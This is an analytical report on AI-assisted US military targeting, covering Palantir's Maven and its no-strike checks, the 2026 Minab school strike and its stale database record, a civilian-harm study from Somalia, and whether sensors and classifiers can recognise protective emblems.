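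On 9 March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a program of record, a formally approved program with a place in the Pentagon's budget. Manson expected the change to be complete by the end of September. An official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that the number of users had grown from about 20,000 in May 2025 to more than 100,000. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. That leaves fewer separate systems in which someone might notice an error.

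### The collateral check

Palantir calls its search the Collateral Concern Check Framework. Palantir engineer Arnav Jagasia explained it in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The software takes the coordinates of a proposed target and looks for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a set distance. The user chooses the distance, the data sets to search and how many times to repeat the check before a strike, but the search always includes the no-strike list.

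Palantir acknowledges that the no-strike list can be out of date. It suggests adding phone location data, or recent photographs and videos from social media and aid groups. Much of what aid workers know arrives as PDFs, pictures and posts, which staff can't review by hand fast enough during a campaign. Palantir's AI tools can scan this material for signs of civilians, including people just passing through, and a user accepts or rejects each finding before it enters the check. That could help with convoys, which the standard estimate of civilian harm leaves out unless someone knows about them.

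These are a vendor's descriptions of what its software can do. They do not show which radius or data sets any command used in Iran. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance there.

### How a search can miss a protected site

Suppose a clinic stands 80 metres from a building that staff have proposed as a target, and the search radius is 100 metres. A correct search returns the clinic. It can come back empty for any of these reasons:

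- The clinic has no entry, because nobody sent its location or nobody recorded it. Recording it under the wrong function can have the same effect.
- The entry has the wrong coordinates. An error of 30 metres in the wrong direction puts the recorded point 110 metres from the target.
- The command is searching an outdated copy. The clinic joined the central list on Tuesday, but the copy dates from Sunday.
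- The radius is too small. At 50 metres, the search would miss the clinic even with perfect data. Large sites are worse if the list stores them as single points, because a target 20 metres from the end of a hospital wing may be 110 metres from the point in the middle.
- The clinic is in a data set that nobody selected, such as a separate file of UN notifications.
- The target moves. A missile launcher passes the check in an open field and then parks beside the clinic before the aircraft arrives.

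If the screen shows only the result, an officer can't tell any of these cases from a search that correctly found nothing. The software could reveal some of them by displaying the age of its copy of the list, the data sets it searched, the search radius, and the time and place of the last check. But it can't detect that a clinic is missing from every list.

Searching more data sets helps if their errors differ. If searching the no-strike list finds 90 percent of protected sites and searching a second source finds half of the rest, the two searches together find 95 percent. If the second source is a copy of the first, searching it finds no additional sites.

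### What volume does to errors and review time

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 percent of the targets that staff nominate are actually protected, and that the check catches 90 percent of those. Twenty people review the nominations, each working 12 hours a day.

| | 100 nominations a day | 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Protected sites among them | 2 | 20 |
| Caught by the check | 1.8 | 18 |
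| Missed by the check | 0.2 | 2 |
| Staff time per nomination | 144 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

The check misses one protected site every five days at the lower volume and two a day at the higher volume, although the software is equally accurate at both. To get back to one miss every five days at the higher volume, the check would have to catch 99 percent of the protected sites nominated, or staff would have to nominate protected sites a tenth as often.

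A site the software misses gets through only if human reviewers miss it too, and they now have a tenth of the time to check each nomination. Suppose they catch half of the missed sites when they have 144 minutes and one in ten when they have 14. Then 0.1 sites a day would get through at the lower volume and 1.8 at the higher one, so ten times as many nominations would produce 18 times as many errors.

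False alarms use up review time too. If the check also flags 10 percent of the nominations that are not protected, 1,000 nominations produce 116 alarms, of which 98 are false.

Palantir's figures suggest even less time. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in a clip broadcast by Democracy Now! that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target.

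Much of the time saved had gone to clerical work. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If that split held for the planners of 2003, and they worked 40-hour weeks, they still had between one and a half and three hours of analysis for each target. Both men were promoting the technology and speaking loosely, but even the drop from one and a half hours to five minutes is too large for clerical savings alone to explain.

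CSIS says Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is a series of exercises in which about 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. CSIS gives no error rate for either group.

### How many targets US forces struck in Iran

Published totals for the war that began on 28 February 2026 differ widely, mostly because they count different things. The main figures for US targets alone are consistent. The Jerusalem Post (2026) and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) relayed CENTCOM's running counts, and other figures come from successive editions of its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026).

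| Time | US targets struck | Source |
|---|---|---|
| After 24 hours | 900 | The Jerusalem Post |
| After 72 hours | 1,700 | The Jerusalem Post |
| After 13 days | About 6,000 | CENTCOM |
| 28 March | More than 11,000 | CENTCOM |
| 1 April | More than 12,300 | Kurdistan24 |
| 6 April | More than 13,000 | CENTCOM |

The first day's figure later rose to "over 1,000", probably because damage reports were still coming in when CENTCOM gave the lower one. The total of more than 15,000 targets by day 14 includes Israeli strikes, which made up more than half, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Ynet News gave a similar figure for Israel's operations, which may be the same joint total. The number of flights, which stood at 13,000 on 1 April, is a separate count that is easy to mistake for the number of targets. The number of munitions also differs from the number of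 targets, because some miss and a large target may need several.

The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The exact number is doubtful because the linked Reuters story is dated 20 March, when CENTCOM's count was still below 11,000. Senior officials have confirmed that the military relied on Maven to identify and rank targets, but they have not confirmed what share of the strikes it was used for.

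Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, or 14 an hour. Maven is capable of far more, 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to an official quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). CSIS explains that on the first day US forces were working through a target list that CENTCOM had kept for years, rather than 1,000 targets newly found by software. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, partly because new targets take time to develop. Both sources of targets create risks for the no-strike check, since records on an old list may be out of date and new targets added in a rush get less review.

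Some targets were also moving or had only just appeared. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said about 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets engaged in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). A check done hours earlier would have been of little use for those targets.

### Early Maven in Somalia

The only published attempt to measure what happened to civilians after Maven arrived is *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). It compares the two years before Maven's image recognition reached a US base in Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. The Intercept published the study on 18 November 2026 with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. Airwars has compiled a database of US actions in Somalia since 2007 from official statements, news reports, social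 media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020).

Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that alleged US strikes rose from 64 to 153 and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven before Maven to more than one in five afterwards.

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that caused harm rose from one in seven to one in five, but the first period had only about nine harmful strikes, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

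Other things also changed besides Maven. In March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted the stricter Obama-era rules, according to The Intercept (2019). Those rules had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules were already in force for the last nine months of the "before" period, so comparing those months with the two years after would be a fairer test. But even that comparison could not separate Maven's effect from that of the other changes, because the military does not disclose which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges this and claims only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm.

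New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars, because its criteria are broad, may attribute other countries' strikes to the United States. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 deaths for the whole period since 2007, counting only incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The study gives a minimum of 104 for just four years, so the study seems to include weaker reports. The US military admits to five deaths, a figure that is probably far too low.

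Early Maven was much cruder than the present platform. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and that Microsoft at one stage reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles". If the study measures any effect of AI, it is the effect of image recognition, and it provides little evidence about searching a no-strike list.

The same article describes one strike in which the software's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. Checking the no-strike list would not have protected them, because nobody had recorded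 the vehicle on it.

Later effects in Somalia will be harder to study. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 strikes there in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026).

### Does the software reduce civilian harm?

Maven's backers hoped it would protect civilians as well as speed up war, and some of the engineers who joined believed better information would mean fewer mistakes. Their case is strongest where a military already has the right information but nobody looks at it, as at Kunduz. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, thinks AI could also improve predictions of how a weapon will damage infrastructure, for instance by accounting for local building materials.

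The objection is that armed forces may use the time they save to carry out more strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

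Supporters and critics of the software could both be right. If it halved the number of civilians killed per strike while forces carried out three times as many strikes, each strike would be safer but total civilian deaths would rise by half. Whether the additional strikes were worth it would depend on what they achieved, and on whether forces would otherwise have carried out fewer strikes or planned the same number less carefully.

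David Deptula, a retired US general who welcomes tools like Palantir's, would not use them in a war with China. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that such a war might involve thousands or tens of thousands of targets a day, and that important ones would be in bunkers far from civilians. Some of these would be, but ports, bridges and power stations usually have people nearby. An automatic check would also be more useful in such a war than in a slow campaign, because officers facing that many targets would have almost no time to search the no-strike list themselves.

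The US military does not keep records of which strikes relied on Maven, so nobody can compare the civilian toll of those strikes with that of others. In February 2024 it struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior CENTCOM technology official said that Maven had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the military later accepted. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had been used in that strike, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that it had, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official had meant.

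## Minab, 2026: a school recorded in one database and missing from another

On the first morning of the Iran war, 28 February 2026, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military's central database still listed the school as part of a naval base. A US analyst had noticed as early as 2019 that the site had changed, but had noted it in a separate tool not connected to the database. This failure differed from the one at Kunduz, where the military had the hospital in its central database but failed to use the record.

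The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late October 2026, so most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. These officials broadly agree that the record was out of date but disagree about why nobody caught the error and how much AI had to do with it.

### The attack and the death toll

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Teachers in Minab called parents and asked them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit.

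Amnesty International reports that the provincial governor put the strike at 10:45. Airwars (2026) quotes an injured teacher and a news report that put it between 11:16 and 11:20. The later time is more likely, because the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30 and one mother remembered a teacher calling her at 11. At least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy next to it, and an Iranian official said there were three.

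Airwars also has the most reliable death toll. Its researchers worked through dozens of sources, matched children to their parents and siblings, and identified 157 of the dead by name. Its range is 157 to 168 dead and 95 to 111 injured, according to Associated Press. A UN mission also counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Higher figures mostly date from the first weeks, when The New York Times (2026) and others had to rely on Iranian officials. The highest, 168 children and 14 adults, comes from Iranian state media, as cited in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* by CNN's Cohen. The 168 was probably an early total misreported as the number of children, since a local prosecutor said in April that 168 had been the count of all the dead and lowered it to 156.

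| Count | Dead | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Minab prosecutor, April, quoted by Airwars | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | 123 children and 34 adults |
| Just Security, March | At least 165 | Pupils, teachers and parents |
| Iranian officials, March, quoted by The New York Times | At least 175 | Mostly children |
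| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

Strong evidence indicates that US forces were responsible for the strike, although President Trump at first blamed Iran and in late June still said, "I don't think it was us." The United States was the only country in the war that used Tomahawk cruise missiles, and The New York Times verified a video of one hitting the naval base beside the school. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the military's own damage assessment indicated that US forces were responsible. By 11 March the investigators had reached the same preliminary conclusion.

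### How a naval building became a school

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when lessons began.

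The building remained on the same block as the base, and the Associated Press places both inside the same walled compound. The school was one of more than 30 with that name, which serve families close to the Guard and other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. None of this made the school a military target, although it may have made the building easier to mistake for one.

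The change was publicly visible. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared even in Iranian business listings.

The military's record was out of date. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps commands develop targets, labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to CENTCOM. Officers at CENTCOM used that data to set the coordinates. The missiles therefore probably hit the building the planners had chosen, whereas at Kunduz the crew attacked a different building from the one the ground force had requested.

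The wrong label probably also kept the school out of the estimate of civilian harm, because analysts had counted it as part of the military compound.

Investigators have also asked about the age of the satellite imagery, which was seven years old according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That is about 14 times the maximum age that 2015 US rules allowed for estimating civilian harm. But a picture from about 2019 should already have shown the fence and the playground, because the fence was at least three years old by then. If the reported age is right, old imagery cannot fully explain the mistake, since avoiding it also required someone to look closely at the picture and question the label.

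Officers who receive old data from the DIA are supposed to update it with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose work the investigators are also examining. Part of the explanation may be that few people had reason to look at Minab. For years the DIA had paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy, which became one of the first US targets.

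George Tenet, then the CIA director, described this weakness to Congress after old maps contributed to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. He said database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

### The analyst's note

In June 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported investigators' findings about the record, and The Decoder summarises its account. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the authoritative target database. Staff reviewed the building several more times, but nobody corrected the database, and the information never reached the commanders.

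An official described the same failure to the Associated Press. One analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but the finding did not spread widely enough among the agencies and military staffs involved. The people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

It is still uncertain how explicit the note was. In a letter relying on press reports, 25 senators wrote that the analyst had noted that the site appeared to have changed from a naval facility into a school (U.S. Senate, 2026). But a source quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes. The difference affects what a better connection could have achieved. A note containing the word "school" could have triggered an automatic alarm, but someone would have had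 to interpret a note about new walls and entrances.

Even an explicit note could protect the building only if someone responsible for the record received it, compared it with the imagery and changed the building's function from military to educational. Staff then had to remove the building from any target list that already included it. Connecting the two systems would have ensured only that the note was received.

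The later reviews are harder to explain than the missing connection. Kaine, a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" (Kaine, 2026). Nobody has published what the reviewers did. If they opened a record marked "naval facility", saw that the building was still standing and confirmed the entry, they made the record look more current without making it more accurate. A review date is only useful if the reviewer had to answer a specific question, such as who uses the building now.

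No aid agency is reported to have notified the United States of the school, and one would hardly have been expected to. But the locations aid agencies do send go into the same database. The agencies have no access to that database, and in the Minab case even a member of the US intelligence community with access to classified tools could not get a correction into it.

### MIDB and MARS

The authoritative target database is still the Modernized Integrated Database, or MIDB. According to The Decoder, it dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. As in Minab, some of the target data for the campaign in Syria in the mid-2010s was old, going back 10 or 20 years.

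In 2018 the DIA began work on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It is meant to take in many kinds of information, including text and intercepted signals, and to automate much of the combining that analysts now do by hand. In November 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that the existing database did not meet current needs and that the DIA had not planned adequately for its replacement. Its main recommendation was a comprehensive plan for involving the other organisations with a stake in the system.

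The GAO was warning about project management and could not have known about one building in Minab, but its advice was relevant to what happened there. If the teams that run separate analysis tools don't help design the new database, those tools may remain separate after it opens.

The expected completion date for MARS kept slipping. In November 2023, DIA director Scott Berrier expected the system to be fully operational in 2025 (ExecutiveGov, 2023). In October 2024, it was only about to receive permission to run on a classified network, according to DefenseScoop. The head of the programme later gave a date of early 2026 and said the old database would close once MARS was ready (Defense Daily, *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*). Harici reports that official targeting data still depended on MIDB because the move to MARS was years behind schedule.

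Whether MARS would have saved the school if it had arrived on time depends on details that are not public. Berrier said the new system "takes everything that's in MIDB" and adds modern tools. If so, it also takes the wrong label, and without the analyst's note it would only have retrieved that label faster. It would have helped if it had also imported the note and flagged the conflict between the note and the label to someone with the authority to settle it.

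When reporters asked the DIA about the flaws and the delay, a spokesperson spoke in general terms about its analysts' thorough work and did not directly address either issue.

### Why vetting was optional

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, say the base was probably a deliberate target, meaning one selected in advance and kept on a list that the United States had built up over decades. CENTCOM maintains the list and military lawyers review it. Staff would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed odd, they could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison.

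Target vetting, which The Decoder also describes as optional, is designed to catch this kind of error. It is probably optional because US doctrine lets the commander decide which targets to prioritise and strike, and vetting brings in analysts from other organisations only to support that decision. Another argument for keeping it optional is that a compulsory review by several agencies could take longer than a missile launcher stays in one place.

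That argument does not apply to a building that has been on a list for years. A rule could require vetting for deliberate targets and leave it optional for urgent ones. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM did review its targets before the war, but nobody has said whether that review included vetting. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and recalled that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

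### The warnings that commanders bypassed

On 7 July 2026 CNN reported that the military's software had shown warnings about the problem. According to The New Arab, the platform used for target development contained alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. Three sources said that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Analysts had not been able to update all the records before the strikes began. Common Dreams similarly reports that the officials received messages about the outdated intelligence shortly before the attack.

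Cohen adds that commanders were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war, and that two sources said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. If it is true, the earlier account of a note lost between two databases is incomplete, because the commanders knew they could not rely on the record, even though they did not know the building was a school.

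An alert of this kind shows only that a record is old, and most old records of naval bases are still correct. If hundreds of records carry the same warning, a commander cannot tell from it which ones are dangerous. A more useful system would have put the Minab building near the top of the list for a new check, because recent pictures showed a fence and a public entrance that were absent from older ones.

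Checking every target may still have been possible. US forces struck roughly 900 targets in the first 24 hours. If all of them had carried a warning, and an analyst had needed two hours to compare each one with recent imagery and public information, the checks would have taken 1,800 hours. Fifty analysts working 12 hours a day could have finished in three days. The figures for analysts and hours are invented, but The New York Times reported that the DIA and its sister agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, and the senators' letter says that the administration spent weeks planning the war. Verification would have been much harder for targets that appeared after the fighting began.

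The warnings also matter legally. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The military might then have replied that its staff did not realise the data was old, but that defence is much weaker if the software had displayed a warning to them. EconoTimes reports that the UN mission went further and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. If recklessness is enough for a war crime, as Margulies argued after Kunduz, a prosecutor would probably have to prove that a particular officer saw the warning and understood that it could mean civilians were in the building.

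### Was the school on the no-strike list?

The Pentagon has not said whether the school was on the no-strike list, and the published leaks do not settle it either.

The school was probably missing from the no-strike list. Compiling such a list starts with a search by function code, which would not have found a building coded as military, so someone would have had to add the school by hand. Former military officials told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school.

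Alternatively, the school may have had a second entry, perhaps from a public list of schools, with slightly different coordinates. In that case the military had the right information, but staff or software failed to compare the two lists. The remedy would then be a better search, whereas a missing entry would require correcting the database.

The target list and the no-strike list draw on the same database, so an error there can put a school on one list and keep it off the other. Software that compares the lists will then find no conflict, however often it runs. In this case, only information from outside the database could have exposed the error, such as a fresh look at the pictures, the analyst's note or a public map.

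The prosecutor's count includes a pharmacy technician from a clinic beside the school. If the clinic was on the no-strike list, a search around the school's coordinates should have returned it and led someone to check the area more closely. It is not public whether the clinic was listed.

Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians from 2024, told the Associated Press that the list was well known to be out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Hegseth cut the centre's staff.

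### What part AI played

AI was suspected almost immediately because the military was using Maven and Claude in the campaign, and investigators looked into its possible role. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake. The Washington Post (2026), which spoke to more than a dozen people, also reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error on the target list.

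Albergotti makes the most detailed case for blaming people rather than AI. He says the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, while analysts had put the Minab base on a list long before. According to him, the analysts missed the changes in the satellite pictures and did not add publicly available information about the school. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can read far more material than an analyst and a simple internet search would have found the school.

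The first half of this argument is convincing, because the building had its military label before Maven existed in its present form, and no published evidence suggests that a language model invented the target. The second half, that AI would have done better, is only a prediction. The military already had AI that could have searched the internet or compared the pictures, and the strike still went ahead. The important question is whether anyone used it to look for reasons not to attack.

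Later reporting gives AI a larger role. In September 2026, Bloomberg published an account of the investigators' findings, based on officials familiar with the inquiry. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises those findings as a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target.

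This does not necessarily contradict the officials who spoke in March. Maven could have recommended a site that had been on CENTCOM's list for years by ranking it highly among the naval targets and suggesting a weapon for it. In that case, people created the error and the software helped turn it into a strike. An old mistake in a database of thousands of sites may do no harm for a decade if nobody has time to plan an attack there.

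Critics of military AI mostly worry about this second step. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) treats Minab as part of a wider problem that AI-enabled targeting creates for the laws of war. Despite his headline, Albergotti concedes much of the point about speed, writing that the more immediate worry is whether reviewers can keep up as AI compiles targets faster, and that in the worst case automation could make deadly errors at scale.

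The timing of the strike gives some support to the argument about speed. Iran closed its schools at 10:15 on the first morning, so the building would probably have been almost empty a day later, and a strike then would have killed far fewer people even with the same wrong label. Maven made a larger first wave easier to plan, but this does not establish that AI was responsible for the timing. Armed forces have long tried to hit as many prepared targets as possible in the first hours of a war, and commanders could have left out targets with outdated records. CNN's sources attribute the decision to ignore the warnings to senior commanders.

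David Petraeus, a retired general and former CENTCOM commander, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but that does not show how carefully that person examined the target or what the software had displayed. To settle the dispute, the Pentagon would have to publish Maven's record of the target: when it entered the system, what the software recommended, which warnings appeared, who dismissed them and how long each reviewer spent on the target.

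### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and assigned it to an unnamed general from outside CENTCOM. According to Cohen, the general submitted findings to CENTCOM in April. A US official said the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. In late June Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and in July Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. Chennamkulath wrote in late September that the full investigation was still unreleased, and on 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, EconoTimes described it as unpublished. The military released its Kunduz report less than seven months after that strike.

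The military has also left out a standard step in assessing the strike's damage. Such assessments have up to three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this third stage for Minab by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike. The US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace this stage, and that the agencies involved should not examine the strike themselves.

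That concern is reasonable, since the DIA had supplied the wrong label. But Cohen's sources offered another motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims about the damage, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said leaders at the Pentagon and CENTCOM did not want a repeat.

CENTCOM allowed only a handful of officers to see what the investigators had learned in their interviews, according to Cohen, although commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that by September CENTCOM had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more widely to verify intelligence. Software that compares every listed building with recent pictures could well find another playground inside a naval base, but a person would still have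 to correct the record before the building was included in a strike plan.

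## Emblems and markings that sensors and software must recognise

In Minab, a wrong database label outweighed the sports field visible in satellite images. A crew may, however, see a marking on a building even if nobody sent, recorded or matched a notification. Even though the gunship at Kunduz had left without the no-strike list, a marking visible to its sensors might have stopped the attack. But the red cross dates from 1864, when soldiers looked for it with the naked eye. Crews now often look through thermal cameras, and software may process the image before they see it.

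### Why a painted cross can disappear

The red and white parts of a flag look alike on a thermal camera because they normally have the same temperature, as Loye explained in *Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (1997). The roof logos on the World Central Kitchen vehicles were probably invisible for the same reason.

In the 1990s the ICRC, where Loye was a technical adviser, tried making the cross from adhesive tape that reflects heat. Tape that faces upwards mirrors the cold sky, so it looks colder than the material around it. In November 1995 the ICRC put four flags, from 2 to 10 metres across, on a roof, and a Swiss army aircraft flew over them with a thermal camera. The camera could pick up the crosses by day and night, although size mattered a great deal and dew weakened the image overnight. In a test at sea that March, crosses of 1.3 square metres on a British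 lifeboat had been hard to identify from a helicopter in rain and thick cloud, and only slightly easier once the cloud lifted. Loye concluded that thermal tape had become essential wherever armies use thermal cameras, but gave no distances or recognition rates.

An emblem's size matters because a camera divides the ground into pixels. If each pixel covers half a metre and the arms of the cross are a third as wide as the flag, each arm is six or seven pixels wide on a 10-metre flag. On a 2-metre flag, which is larger than most car roofs, each arm is barely more than one pixel wide and blurs into the background.

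Paint doesn't make an emblem visible to radar either, because a radar image depends on how surfaces reflect radio waves. A hospital could instead transmit a signal. According to *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026), the law has allowed for this since 1977, when Additional Protocol I introduced light and radio signals, which some medical ships and aircraft now use.

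*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to buildings and autonomous weapons. A hospital sends out a radar signal. An approaching weapon locates the source and checks a database for a protected site registered there. It then sends a radio query to an identification tag at the hospital and breaks off the attack if the tag responds. The paper reports no tests. The database check also has the same problems as other lists of protected sites. Such tags have a range of about two kilometres at best, which a missile flying at 250 metres a second covers in eight seconds.

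Mobile medical teams and wounded soldiers could not carry a radar beacon. For them, the same authors suggest instead tagging every hand-held weapon in the world and treating anyone without a tag as protected. This seems unworkable, since every army and manufacturer would have to take part, and a fighter could gain protection by removing the tag.

### What recognition software can output

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures and can answer only with the classes on its list. A typical one gives each class a raw score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

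share of a class = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all classes

Suppose the software's list of categories contains "truck", "tank" and "missile launcher", and a picture of an ambulance gets scores of 2, 0 and −1. The software reports 84 percent truck, 11 percent tank and 4 percent missile launcher. It cannot report "ambulance" or "protected", however clear the red cross on the roof is, because neither category is on the list. Software that searches a whole scene usually has a "background" class too, and it puts markings it has never learned in that class. At one stage, early Maven's only categories were "people" and "vehicles", so it could at best have called an ambulance a vehicle.

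Developers can make software recognise an emblem by adding it as a class, training on many pictures of it, and writing a rule for what happens when the software finds one. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz et al., 2021) shows this with Faster R-CNN, a standard open-source detector, on video of a mobile military field hospital. The detector draws one box around each tent or truck and another around each red cross. If a cross's box lies inside a tent's box, the software can infer that the cross is on the tent. Two Australian companies ran trials that applied the same method to surrender, with classes such as a person holding a white flag or raising both hands.

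These pictures show that a detector can find an emblem, but they do not measure how often it misses one. A useful test would report misses and false alarms separately for each sensor, distance and kind of weather. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of emblems in daylight video and 20 percent in thermal video. If 90 percent of the test pictures are from daylight video, its average is 87.5 percent, which is almost no help in predicting how it would perform in a night strike.

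Devitt and colleagues think software that recognises protective emblems might have saved medical workers in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition hit hospitals that had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. The software might have helped if the aircraft's sensors showed the crescent and the crew overlooked it. But Devitt and colleagues also note that many pilots use infrared, which may not show a coloured marking at all, and software can't recognise a marking that the sensor didn't record.

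Athena AI, an Australian product, is closer to something a soldier could use. It looks for protected symbols, non-combatants, injuries and signs of surrender, and warns the operator that the person or object must not be attacked. The operator can also see the software's confidence and the probability of blast damage. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios of difficult decisions, and workshops with lawyers, ethicists and engineers produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The article describes a careful process but gives no accuracy figures, and independent evaluation was still under way. One co-author works for the company.

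Even an accurate detector recognises only a symbol, not a legal status. *Digital Emblems*, a draft of technical requirements by Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues (2026), says that most medical aid groups use their own logos instead of the red cross. A detector trained only on the Geneva emblems would not have recognised World Central Kitchen's logo, even in daylight. The software must therefore never treat the absence of a recognised emblem as evidence that a target is military.

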